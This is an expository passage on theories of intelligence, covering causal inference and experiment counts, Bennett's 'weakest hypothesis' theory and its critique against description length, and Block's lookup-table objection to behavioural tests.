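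A model that can be used to answer questions at one level can also be used to answer those below it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that observing is an intervention that sets nothing. Going up a level is harder. The barometer shows the gap between seeing and doing, and a drug trial can show the gap between doing and imagining. Suppose half the patients who receive the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug might do nothing, or it might save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial would give the same results in both cases, however many patients it had. But if a patient received the drug and died, she would have died anyway if the drug does nothing, and lived without it if the drug saves some patients and kills others. Nobody can rerun the trial on her without the drug to find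 out which is true.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that such gaps are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, which consist of variables of interest, background factors with their probabilities, and a function for each variable that determines its value from the other variables and the background factors. In a model of the barometer, the inputs to the function for the needle's position are the pressure and perhaps the friction in the mechanism. Intervening on the needle replaces that function with a fixed value.

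The theorem is that, for almost all such models, complete information at one level does not determine the answers to questions at the next. Exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational. More computing power or more data of the same kind cannot supply those answers, because the missing information is not in the data.

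This is a strong result against judging a system by predictive accuracy alone, since a perfect predictor may have no basis for choosing an action. Observation can still answer causal questions, but only when combined with causal assumptions, a requirement philosophers sum up as "no causes in, no causes out". If we assume that pressure affects the needle and the storm, and that nothing else affects both, we can calculate the figure of 0.31 from records of the pressure, needle and storms without touching the needle. Pearl and others have worked out which assumptions are enough to answer which questions.

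The theorem also applies differently to agents than to forecasters. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, at the level of doing. Solomonoff's predictor only receives observations, whereas Legg and Hutter's agents are always intervening. An agent that pushes the needle can learn what pushing does, but it may know nothing about the effects of actions it has never taken. Whether a model trained only to predict text can acquire causal knowledge is a separate question, because some of that text describes experiments.

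### How many experiments are enough

To say that one learner finds causes more efficiently than another, we need some idea of how few experiments would be enough. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked this out for a system of N variables in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. In each experiment, the researcher randomises some variables, as a drug trial randomises who gets the drug, and observes the rest.

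If an experiment randomises exactly one of two variables and the other responds, we know that the first affects the second. If the other doesn't respond, the second may affect the first or there may be no link. If the experiment randomises neither, we learn whether they are linked but not in which direction. If it randomises both, we learn nothing about the pair. So for each pair we need one experiment that randomises only one variable, and a second that randomises either only the other or neither.

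With 16 variables, five experiments are enough. The researcher numbers the variables in binary, from 0000 to 1111. The first experiment randomises the eight variables whose first digit is 1, the second randomises those whose second digit is 1, and so on for all four digits. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each of the 120 pairs, at least one of these four experiments randomises one variable and not the other. But variable 1111 is randomised every time, so if variable 0111 does not respond to it, we cannot tell whether 0111 affects 1111 or the two are unconnected. A fifth experiment, in which the researcher randomises nothing and only observes, settles these cases.

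The general rule is

number of experiments = ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that this many are always enough and that, in the worst case, no plan can manage with fewer. A researcher who can randomise only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case, which is 15 for 16 variables. One who can randomise up to k at a time, where k is less than half of N, needs

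(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k

For 16 variables and k = 4, this gives 7. These numbers are small, given that 16 variables can form more than 10⁴⁶ causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

The bounds depend on strong assumptions. The researcher must have measured every common cause of the variables, the system must have no feedback loops, and the way cases entered the sample must not distort the results. Each experiment must also supply enough data to show exactly which variables are independent of each other. The bounds apply to the number of experiments, not the number of observations, so a single experiment on a noisy system might need thousands of cases.

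Many systems need fewer experiments than the worst case, in which every pair of variables is linked, because observation can reveal the direction of some links. Suppose flat batteries and broken bulbs occur independently, but among torches that do not light, those with working bulbs are more likely to have flat batteries. Under the same assumptions, this pattern fits only a graph in which the battery and the bulb both affect the light.

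These results give this view a standard for comparing learners. If two learners face the same system and may perform the same experiments, the one that needs 5 experiments is more efficient than the one that needs 15. But a learner that can change only one variable at a time may need three times as many experiments as one that can change several, however well it chooses them. Counting experiments also ignores how much each one costs and how dangerous it is. There is no generally accepted formula that combines experiments, observations, computation and risk.

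### Adaptation speed as a clue to causes

A learner can also find causes from changes it did not make. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, suggested that a model that gets the direction of causation right will adapt fastest when circumstances change, because it will have less to relearn.

Suppose the barometer moves to a stormier coast, where the pressure is low on 60 per cent of days instead of 30. The instrument works as before, so a model in which pressure drives the needle has to change only that one number. A model in which the needle drives the pressure has to change all three of its numbers:

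| Probability in the backward model | Old coast | New coast |
|---|---|---|
| Needle reads low | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Pressure is low when the needle reads low | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Pressure is low when the needle reads high | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The difference grows with the number of values each variable can take. If cause and effect each have N possible values and only the probabilities of the cause change, the correct model has to relearn N − 1 numbers and the backward model N² − 1, or 9 and 99 when N = 10. Bengio and colleagues tested the N = 10 case in 10,000 simulations. The two models fitted the original data equally well, but the correct one adapted faster after the change. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually closed, because with enough new data either model can learn the new probabilities.

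They then used adaptation speed to discover the direction. The learner starts with some probability s that A causes B and tries to reduce

R = −log [ s · L(A→B) + (1 − s) · L(B→A) ]

Each L is the probability that a model gave to the new data while adapting to them. A model that adapts faster has a higher L, so the learner lowers R by shifting s towards that model, without being told which variable changed.

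Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the correct causal model does not always adapt faster than the backward one. They point out that training speed depends mainly on how far the model's parameters have to move, not on how many have to change. When the cause changes, the correct model has the advantage that counting parameters would predict. If each variable has K values, the backward model starts at least K times as far from its target as the correct one, measured by squared distance. When the effect changes, the backward model can start closer. In simulations where this change made the effect independent of the cause, the backward model often adapted faster.

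Le Priol and colleagues also found that the size of the advantage depended on how the data were generated. The earlier simulations had produced effects whose values were more evenly distributed than those of the causes, which is itself a clue to the direction of causation. When they removed this asymmetry, the correct model had only a slight advantage after a change to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after a change to the effect.

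Later work gives the idea limited support. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted slightly faster than other modular models, mostly by updating the modules that an intervention had affected. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) describes cases in which the causal model adapts faster and one in which it ties with the alternative, because both have to change the same parameters. Fast adaptation is therefore useful evidence about causal direction if changes usually affect causes, but it can't define which direction is correct.

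### Causal identity

To learn from its own experiments, a system has to distinguish the times it pushed the barometer's needle down from the times the needle fell by itself. If it had caused half the low readings in its data but did not record which ones, it would find that storms followed 52 per cent of low readings, which is wrong both for the readings it caused and for those it did not. Pearl's notation marks interventions in an equation, but a machine has to learn to recognise them.

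Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, define a causal identity for b as a policy that classifies the interventions b makes, where b may be a person, an animal or a machine. They write c_a^b for the causal identity that system a has learned for b.

"Policy" has a precise meaning here. A statement is a set of facts that a body can express together, and a completion of a statement contains all of these facts and possibly more. A task consists of a set of inputs I and a set of correct outputs O, which are some of the completions of the inputs. A policy π is a statement that limits which outputs are possible. It is correct if

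E_I ∩ E_π = O

where E_I is the set of all completions of the inputs and E_π the set of all completions of the policy. In words, the policy allows every correct output and no others. For the barometer, the inputs would describe falls of the needle, and the correct outputs would add whether b had caused each one. A rule that b caused a fall whenever b's finger was on the dial would be a causal identity for b, provided that it sorted all the falls correctly. More than one policy may be correct for the falls seen so far, and Bennett would prefer the weakest, which leaves the most outcomes open.

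Causal identities can also contain one another. System a can learn how b predicts a's behaviour, as when a chess player expects her opponent to be looking out for a sacrifice. Bennett and colleagues use such layers in a theory of consciousness. The concept matters for defining intelligence because it covers a step that a causal graph takes for granted, which is identifying who acted. But a system that knows who acted must still learn what the action did, and the definition puts no limit on how many observations it may use to learn this.

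### How people find causes

An ideal learner would assign a probability to every possible causal graph and update all of them after each observation. This soon becomes impractical because the number of graphs grows from 25 for three variables to 543 for four and 29,281 for five. With five on-off variables, the learner can also choose among 243 interventions, since it can switch each variable on, switch it off or leave it alone.

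In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017) propose that people keep just one graph in mind and revise it by adding, removing or reversing one link at a time, relying on the rest of the graph as it stands. The title comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others.

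In their experiments, people could switch components of small systems on or off. Suppose x activates y and y activates z. An active cause turns on its effect with probability 0.8, and any component can also come on by itself with probability 0.1. If the learner switches y on, z comes on with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, but x comes on with probability only 0.1. From a single test like this, the learner gets evidence about the links on either side of y and can revise those without reconsidering the whole graph.

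Previous studies had found that people do much better than chance at such problems but worse than an ideal learner. They stick to their current graph for too long, and when they change it, they give too much weight to recent evidence. We would expect both habits from someone who keeps a single graph and forgets the older data. The model of local revision fitted the data best overall in the three experiments that Bramley and colleagues analysed, but individuals differed considerably. A simpler rule, under which people draw a link from whatever they switched on to whatever then lit up, also fitted well.

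People also learn what kinds of cause to expect. Jiang and Lucas (2022), in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, give the example of a child testing two batteries with a small lamp, where each battery is equally likely to be good or dead. If one good battery is enough to light the lamp, testing one alone gives a full bit of information, while testing both together gives about 0.8. If the lamp needs two good batteries, testing one gives no information, because the lamp stays dark either way. A child who has learned how such lamps work will therefore choose better tests next time.

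To see whether people do this, Jiang and Lucas had 212 participants put blocks on a virtual machine and work out which ones activated it. For some participants one right block was enough, while for others the machine needed two. Jiang and Lucas expected participants whose new machine worked like their earlier ones to choose better tests than those whose new machine worked differently, and the results broadly supported this.

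A 2014 study by Lucas, Gopnik and two colleagues found that preschool children were quicker than adults to accept that a machine needed two blocks to activate it. The adults tended to keep expecting one block to be enough. Past experience can therefore reduce the number of trials a learner needs when a system is of a familiar kind, but increase it when the system is unfamiliar. Chollet's problem of priors arises here too.

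Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, a review of research on people and machines, conclude that people look for causal models good enough to act on. Physicists can describe how a vase breaks in terms of stress and spreading cracks, but its owner only needs to know that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Most everyday events have one or a few such causes, which makes the causes easier to learn. People can also avoid many of the difficulties of inferring causes from records by trying things. When trying something is impractical, they imagine the result, and they learn a great deal from other people's demonstrations and explanations. Someone who is told that the cat broke the vase learns the cause without an experiment, so a measure that counts only a learner's own trials omits one of the main ways people reduce the number of trials they need.

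The review also finds that people want workable causal explanations so much that they sometimes see causes where there are none. A fair measure would have to penalize a learner for naming false causes as well as for missing real ones, because otherwise guessing would be the quickest way to score well.

### Which variables a cause relates

The view requires a system to identify what produced its observations, but the answer depends on how we describe the world. The cat and the cracks are both good answers to why the vase broke. Some variables have no definite effects. Raising someone's total cholesterol, for example, may be harmful or harmless, depending on which type of cholesterol rises. Lange and Kording accept that causal models depend on an agent's goals and point of view. Even Joseph Halpern and Pearl's standard definition of the cause of a particular event applies only relative to a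 chosen model (*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, 2026).

This resembles the problem of the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure, but it is less serious because an experiment can show that a causal claim is wrong once we have fixed the variables and the ways of changing them, while no experiment can show that a reference machine is wrong. A defender of the view can also make finding good variables part of the test, since a learner that distinguishes the types of cholesterol will predict the effects of diets and drugs better than one that does not.

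Most causal methods assume that someone has already chosen the variables. Bengio and colleagues went slightly further by training a program to turn raw data into variables, and found that the right variables led to faster adaptation. Bennett and colleagues propose that an organism start with what is good or bad for it and form the objects that help it predict this. Under both proposals, whoever tests a system must still decide which choice of variables should get the highest score.

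### Mathematics

If intelligence were only efficiency in finding causes, a great mathematician's ability to prove theorems would not count as intelligence. Mathematicians can't change a mathematical fact to see what follows, for example by making 7 even to see what happens to its factors. King distinguishes mathematics, where proofs establish claims, from the natural sciences, where experiments support them.

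One reply is that mathematicians do experiment, on their own attempts. In *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs for 11 open-ended mathematical tasks, and a scoring program judges each attempt. *ExpEvolve* treats running a program as an intervention, in which the system sets the program's design and observes its score. The system compares programs with and without a given idea to find out which ideas raise the score.

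They also prove that shared ideas can save many trials. With a million unrelated candidate programs, the number of evaluations needed to find one of the best is proportional to a million. If ten known features determine the scores, each contributing separately, the number is proportional to 10 × ln 1,000,000, or about 140. In practice, the system needed up to five times fewer evaluations than competing systems.

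But the causes it finds are reasons why one program scores higher than another, not causes of mathematical facts, and Chen and colleagues note that their method does not need to recover a causal graph. The reply therefore applies better to searching for a solution than to proving a theorem. A supporter could follow Deutsch and speak of explanations instead of causes, since a good proof can explain why a theorem is true. The definition would then cover mathematics, but it would lose the exact test that interventions provide of whether a learner has found the causes. It seems better to accept that the definition describes how well a system learns about the physical and social world, and that mathematical ability needs a separate account.

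### Causes that no available data can reveal

Some experiments are impossible, such as moving the moon to see what happens to the tides. Others would be wrong, such as making a random half of a group of teenagers smoke for forty years. Without the smoking experiment, as Lange and Kording explain, a hidden trait could always be making people both want to smoke and likely to develop lung cancer. More records of the same kind cannot rule this out, so researchers need knowledge of the subject or other kinds of data, such as natural events that resemble experiments. Hidden common causes like this also violate the assumptions behind the limit of five experiments for 16 variables.

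Pearl and others have developed algorithms that take a set of assumptions, a type of data and a question, and return either a formula for the answer or a report that no formula exists. For two variables that may share an unmeasured cause, records alone give no formula. There is also no formula if the data come from the drug trial and the question is whether a particular patient would have survived without the drug.

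A definition that rewarded only complete success would give every learner zero on such problems, even though learners can differ. One may reduce the possible graphs from 543 to three and know which experiment would distinguish them, while another confidently picks one of the three. A good test would include some systems whose causes the permitted experiments cannot reveal, and would score the first learner higher even if the second happened to guess right.

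## Whether a learner should prefer the shortest or the weakest hypothesis

A child who has never learned addition sees four sums: 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4. She could conclude that the answer is the total of the two numbers, or that it is one more than the first number. Both rules fit all four sums but give different answers to 2 + 3. Any learner that goes beyond its examples needs a way to choose between such rules, so every definition of intelligence that rewards efficient learning depends on what makes one rule a better choice than another.

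In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) argues that a learner should choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the examples, meaning the one that leaves the most outcomes open, rather than the shortest, as is usually advised. His maxim is that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". A short hypothesis need not be weak. His example, "all things are blue crabs", is short but rules out nearly everything, and a long statement may rule out nothing.

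### The case for short hypotheses

There are few short hypotheses, so it would be a surprising coincidence if a short one fitted a lot of data and was still badly wrong. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of cases. The chance that a bad rule fits n randomly chosen examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). At most 2ᵏ rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so the chance that any bad rule among them fits is less than 2ᵏ · e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

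n ≥ [k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / ε

examples. If a 20-bit rule fits 185 random examples, we can be 99 per cent confident that it is wrong in no more than a tenth of cases. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to k/ε.

This argument assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases the learner will meet, but not that the world is simple. The sampling assumption is false for the child, because the second number in all her sums is 1. We must also fix the language of the descriptions before seeing the data, because otherwise we could give any rule a short name afterwards. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) states this condition in its version of the proof.

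There are few short hypotheses, so one that fits the data is unlikely to be a coincidence. The lecture notes *Why prefer short hypotheses?* give a standard objection to this argument, which is that there are many other small sets of hypotheses. Decision trees with a prime number of nodes that only use attributes beginning with Z are also rare, so one that fits the data is equally unlikely to be a coincidence. The argument therefore supports committing to a small set of hypotheses in advance, but it does not show that they should be short.

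### Bennett's formalism

Bennett begins with the states the world could be in. A fact is something that is true in some states and false in others, such as "the lamp is on". A vocabulary is a finite set of facts that a particular body can register or bring about. A statement is any set of facts from the vocabulary that can be true together. The extension of a statement x is the set of all statements that include it, and its weakness is the size of that set:

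E_x = { y ∈ L : x ⊆ y }

w(x) = |E_x|

Here L is the set of all statements in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "the lamp is on" and "the door is open". The statement that the lamp is on has a weakness of 2, because we can leave it as it is or add that the door is open. The statement that both are true has a weakness of 1. The empty statement, which asserts nothing, has a weakness of 4.

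As with causal identities, a policy is correct for a task if it allows all the correct outputs for the task's inputs and no others. The examples a learner has seen form a small task, which Bennett calls the child, inside a larger one, the parent. Several policies may be correct for the child, and the learner has to choose one without seeing the parent. It generalises if the policy it chooses is also correct for the parent.

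The child's four sums come from a parent task of sixteen sums, since each of the two numbers being added can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If she writes the answer with three binary digits, it can be anything from 0 to 7, so there are 16 × 8 = 128 possible lines such as "2 + 3 = 5". For simplicity, the table counts only complete lines.

| Hypothesis | Lines allowed for the 4 seen questions | Lines allowed for the 12 unseen questions | Total |
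|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four seen sums are allowed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The answer is one more than the first number | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| The answer is the total | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Seen questions have the seen answers, and any other question can have any answer | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The stored list of seen sums is the strongest hypothesis in the table, because it rules out every answer to an unseen question. Addition is weaker and gives the right answer to all sixteen sums. Bennett has this contrast in mind. But the rule of adding one to the first number is just as weak as addition, so weakness gives no reason to prefer either. The weakest hypothesis is the permissive rule in the last row, which allows any answer to the unseen sums. A learner that maximises weakness will choose it whenever the vocabulary can express it.

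### The theorem

Bennett assumes that every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely, on the grounds that the environment has no preference among goals. He then counts the tasks to which a hypothesis would generalise. Suppose there are N possible outputs for questions outside the examples, and the hypothesis allows m of them. Any set of those N outputs might turn out to be the correct ones, which gives 2ᴺ possibilities. In 2ᵐ of these, every correct output is one that the hypothesis allows. Bennett therefore gives the probability of generalising as

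2ᵐ / 2ᴺ

which is highest for the weakest hypothesis. He concludes that maximising weakness is both necessary and sufficient for the best chance of generalising. Another criterion may do better on selected pairs of child and parent tasks, but it must do worse over all tasks.

He also claims that minimising description length, which here means the number of facts in a hypothesis, is neither necessary nor sufficient. His proof uses a vocabulary in which two hypotheses fit the examples. One consists of the fact z and has two completions, and the other consists of the facts j and k and has four, so the shortest hypothesis is not the weakest. The example is correct, but it depends on the vocabulary having a word for z and none for "j and k". If we added a word for "j and k", both hypotheses would be one fact long.

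The main proof has a more serious problem. Bennett defines a correct hypothesis as one that allows exactly the correct outputs, but he also counts cases where it allows wrong outputs along with the correct ones. In the sums example, where N is 96, the formula gives addition a probability of 2⁻⁸⁴ and the permissive rule a probability of 1, even though the permissive rule allows 2 + 3 = 7.

If we apply the exact definition instead, the advantage of weakness disappears. For any given set of questions, each hypothesis allows one particular set of outputs, so it is correct for exactly one of the possible tasks with those questions. Every hypothesis is therefore correct for the same number of tasks, and has the same chance of being correct if all tasks are equally likely. The theorem shows only that a weak hypothesis is less likely to rule out a correct answer, not that it is more likely to identify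 one.

Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, renames weakness "freedom", because people hated the old name, and proves a more careful version. Each future question now comes with a random set of required outputs, and a hypothesis survives if it allows all of them. Bennett notes that this does not penalise a hypothesis for allowing too much. If a hypothesis allows a_c outputs for question c, its freedom is

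w = Π (2^(a_c) − 1)

where the product covers all the questions. Addition allows one answer to each question, so its freedom is 1, the lowest possible. The permissive rule's freedom is 255¹², or about 8 × 10²⁸. This ranking makes sense for a task such as drawing a cat, where many outputs are acceptable and a system that can produce only one has learned too little. It makes no sense for arithmetic. A forecaster who followed the permissive rule would have to spread her probability over eight answers and would lose three bits on every unseen sum, whereas one who knew how to add would lose none.

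Logicians had faced a similar difficulty in abduction, or inferring an explanation from an observation. Suppose all sparrows are birds, all birds lay eggs, and we learn that a neighbour's pet lays eggs. *ABox Abduction via Forgetting in ALC (Long Version)* (2018) applies the rule of semantic minimality, which favours "it is a bird" over "it is a sparrow" because being a sparrow assumes more than the observation requires. The weakest explanation would be "it lays eggs", which explains nothing. The logicians exclude it by listing in advance which terms an explanation may use. Bennett's learner needs a similar restriction on its vocabulary to exclude the permissive rule.

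### The binary arithmetic experiments

Bennett compared the two criteria on addition and multiplication of two-bit numbers. Each of the sixteen possible calculations was a string of eight bits, four for the two numbers and four for the result. In each trial, a program picked one of the eight positions, and the task was to fill in the bit there from the other seven. The program received a random selection of complete strings as examples and found the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them. A hypothesis passed if it allowed the correct string and no other in all sixteen cases. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

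| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest passed | Shortest passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypotheses passed between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. Bennett's later papers describe this as an improvement of 110 to 500 per cent, but it is 10 to 400 per cent. The fivefold difference comes from multiplication with six examples, where at most about 13 of the weakest hypotheses and about three of the shortest passed. For addition with six examples, the difference is well within the margin of error. The results for 14 examples are much firmer and clearly favour weakness.

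Bennett also measured what share of the sixteen correct strings each hypothesis allowed. With ten examples of addition, the average was 91 per cent for the weakest and 69 per cent for the shortest. This measure favours weak hypotheses because it does not count the wrong strings they allow, so the permissive rule would score 100 per cent.

But the permissive rule would almost never pass the stricter test, because it allows both values of the missing bit in every unseen case. The weakest hypotheses passed in up to 68 per cent of trials, so the program must have chosen from a set that excluded the permissive rule. Part of its success may therefore come from which hypotheses were available. Arithmetic is also a poor test of the theorem, because the theorem assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and most of those tasks have no pattern.

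Bennett argues that weakness also explains the success of the Apperception Engine, a Google DeepMind program that finds general rules behind sequences. The engine considers only rules that apply to everything of a given kind, which tends to make its hypotheses weak. But *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) cites the same engine as an example of choosing hypotheses by description length, so its success does not show which criterion is better.

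### The reply from compression

Defenders of compression can object that the experiments did not test their method in full. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, all versions of minimum description length add two quantities: the length of the hypothesis, and the length of the data when we describe them with its help. Bennett's version counts only the hypothesis. A related method, which *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses, has the formula

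total length = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h)

where h is the hypothesis and E the examples. A long hypothesis wins only if it shortens the description of the examples by more than its own extra length.

In the example of the four sums, suppose a sender tells a receiver the hypothesis and then which of the allowed lines she saw. Writing out one line in full takes 7 bits, so the stored list takes 28. Picking one of its four lines takes 2 bits, or 8 for all four examples, which makes 36 in total. Addition allows 16 lines, so each example takes 4 bits and the total is 16 bits plus the length of the rule. The permissive rule has to include the same four lines as the stored list, which takes at least 28 bits. It allows 100 lines, so each example takes about 6.6 bits and the total is at least 54.

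Addition therefore beats the stored list if the rule takes fewer than 20 bits to describe. With 14 examples, it wins even if the rule takes 95 bits, because the list gets longer with every example. The permissive rule loses in both cases. Two-part description length thus penalises hypotheses that are too specific or too vague, whereas weakness penalises only those that are too specific. But two-part description length can distinguish addition from adding one to the first number only by the lengths of the two rules, which depend on the language they are written in.

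### Computational dualism

Bennett has a second reason for rejecting program length. In Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine. Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, traces this to a mistaken picture of the mind. Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland, an organ in the brain. Bennett thinks AI theorists have replaced the mind with software, the body with hardware, and the gland with a machine that interprets the software. He calls this view computational dualism.

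He writes a system's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the machine that interprets it, and f₃ is the environment, which determines whether the result is a success. If a technician swaps the wires to a robot's left and right wheels, the robot will crash even though its software is unchanged. A claim about the software's performance is therefore incomplete until we specify the machine and the environment.

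Bennett's alternative draws on enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment form one system. For example, someone doing long division on paper is using the paper as part of their thinking. Bennett therefore describes the whole system by its inputs and outputs, with no separate software to interpret. Weakness depends on what a rule allows, so two programs that behave identically have the same weakness, even if they are written differently and one is longer.

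The charge applies well to definitions that rank programs without a body. It matters less for prediction. Bennett acknowledges that a different reference machine changes the number of errors Solomonoff induction makes only by a constant. Engineers who test a robot or a chatbot also test the software and hardware together, whatever they believe about the mind.

### Whether the vocabulary is a reference machine by another name

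Which hypothesis is weakest depends on the vocabulary, as a worked example in Bennett's 2022 paper shows. The task concerns strings of four bits in which the last two bits copy the first two. The learner has seen only 1111 and 0101, so the second bit has always been 1. Bennett gives the copying rule as the weakest hypothesis that fits, since it allows four of the sixteen strings. But his vocabulary can also express "the third bit equals the first, and the fourth is 1". This hypothesis fits the examples and is just as weak, but two of the four strings it allows are wrong. If we add the fact "the second bit is 0 or the last two bits copy the first two" to the vocabulary, that fact becomes the weakest hypothesis that fits, with ten strings allowed.

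Bennett can answer that nobody chooses the vocabulary arbitrarily, because it consists of what a body's sensors and circuits can register. This distinguishes it from a reference machine, which has no physical basis. But two bodies with different sensors may still rank the same hypotheses differently. Anyone describing a computer must also decide whether its facts concern single transistors, bytes or whole programs. Bennett says that the vocabulary must be small in practice, since a vocabulary of v facts can have up to 2ᵛ statements, which is 4,096 for 12 facts and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Someone therefore has to select the facts, and a good selection may solve much of the learning problem in advance.

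### Why simple hypotheses usually generalise

If a hypothesis's length has no effect on how well it generalises, the success of simple hypotheses needs another explanation. Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that weakness is a confounder, so simplicity and good generalisation go together because of weakness, just as a low barometer reading and a storm go together because of low air pressure.

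Bennett's argument begins with an unlimited vocabulary that has a separate word for every possible fact. Every hypothesis could then be one word long, so we couldn't use length to choose between them. Real bodies have room for only a limited number of words, so most hypotheses need several. Engineers design programming languages so that widely useful operations are short to write. Bennett argues that natural selection does something similar, because it favours animals that can adapt to many situations with limited resources. As a result, weak hypotheses usually have short forms.

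This account of why our own languages make good rules look simple is plausible, but it is partly true by definition. In Bennett's formalism, adding a fact to a statement makes it longer and can never make it weaker, so length and weakness must be related. He argues for the claim about natural selection but does not test it. In his 2025 survey, he adds that a learner can pursue both simplicity and weakness, a milder position than the title of his 2023 paper suggests.

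*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) estimated how often a neural network with random parameters would compute a given function. The probabilities varied by many orders of magnitude, and simple functions were far more likely. This would explain why networks find simple rules, but not why those rules are so often correct. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) points out that simplicity is a good assumption only on average. The assumption can do harm in shortcut learning, as when a network learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them.

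### Weakness in neural networks

Bennett extended his argument to neural networks in 2026. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, and it may stop at a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the error, or at a sharp one, where they affect it a lot. Networks at flat minima tend to generalise better. Bennett's *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* points out that rescaling the parameters can make a minimum look a hundred times sharper without changing any of the network's predictions. He concludes that weakness, not flatness, causes the better generalisation. Other researchers had already argued that flatness is not the cause, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that the best solution can be flat or sharp, depending on the function the network has to learn. This finding supports Bennett's view that we should look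 at what a network does rather than at its parameters, but it does not test weakness.

Bennett's most recent experiments use Explorative Modeling, a training method for systems that generate images or text. The system produces K outputs for each example and learns only from the one closest to it. In ordinary training K is 1, and a system that always gives one common answer can do as well as a more varied one. A larger K rewards variety. Bennett trained small networks in 144 runs and found that a larger K increased their freedom or left it at its maximum. He then chose between trained networks by their scores on held-out examples and, separately, by their freedom. The networks with more freedom did better on a broader task in 29 of 30 cases.

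These results are encouraging for tasks with many acceptable outputs. Part of the freedom method's advantage may come from having seen inputs from the broader task, though without the answers. Bennett gives an example where more freedom gives worse results. Suppose three outputs are equally likely to be wanted and each system has two tries. One system can produce only two of the outputs, each half the time, and succeeds in 50 per cent of cases. Another can produce all three but gives the same one 99.8 per cent of the time, and succeeds in 33 per cent. Bennett calls his theory "fairly obscure", and all these tests of weakness are his own.

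## The lookup table objection

The child who stored only the four sums she had seen could not answer a fifth. With a complete list, though, she would never meet a new question. Critics of predictive accuracy build an argument on this:

1. For any finite set of questions that have right answers, there could be a table that pairs each question with its answer.
2. A device that finds the question in the table and copies out the answer is always right.
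3. Such a device has no intelligence.
4. Therefore, always being right is not enough to make something intelligent.

The tide table is a small example of a lookup table that predicts well. Anyone who defines intelligence as predictive accuracy has to claim that predicting well is sufficient for intelligence. The objection is only to that claim, and an intelligent system may still need to predict well.

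### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Six years later Claude Shannon and John McCarthy remarked that a machine with a large enough stock of stored replies could pass without thinking in any ordinary sense. The philosopher Ned Block developed this remark into a detailed argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

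Block first makes the test harder to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, had posed as a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stricter definition, on which a system is intelligent if it is able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that someone can define "sensible". He then describes a machine that meets this definition:

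1. Take every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences is enormous but finite.
2. Keep the sequences in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. A large team of programmers does this, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. Record these conversations on tape.
4. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
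5. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly whatever anyone types, but it only searches and copies. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and wrote it down.

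Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He rules out only processes as elementary as the machine's. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but had a very different psychology.

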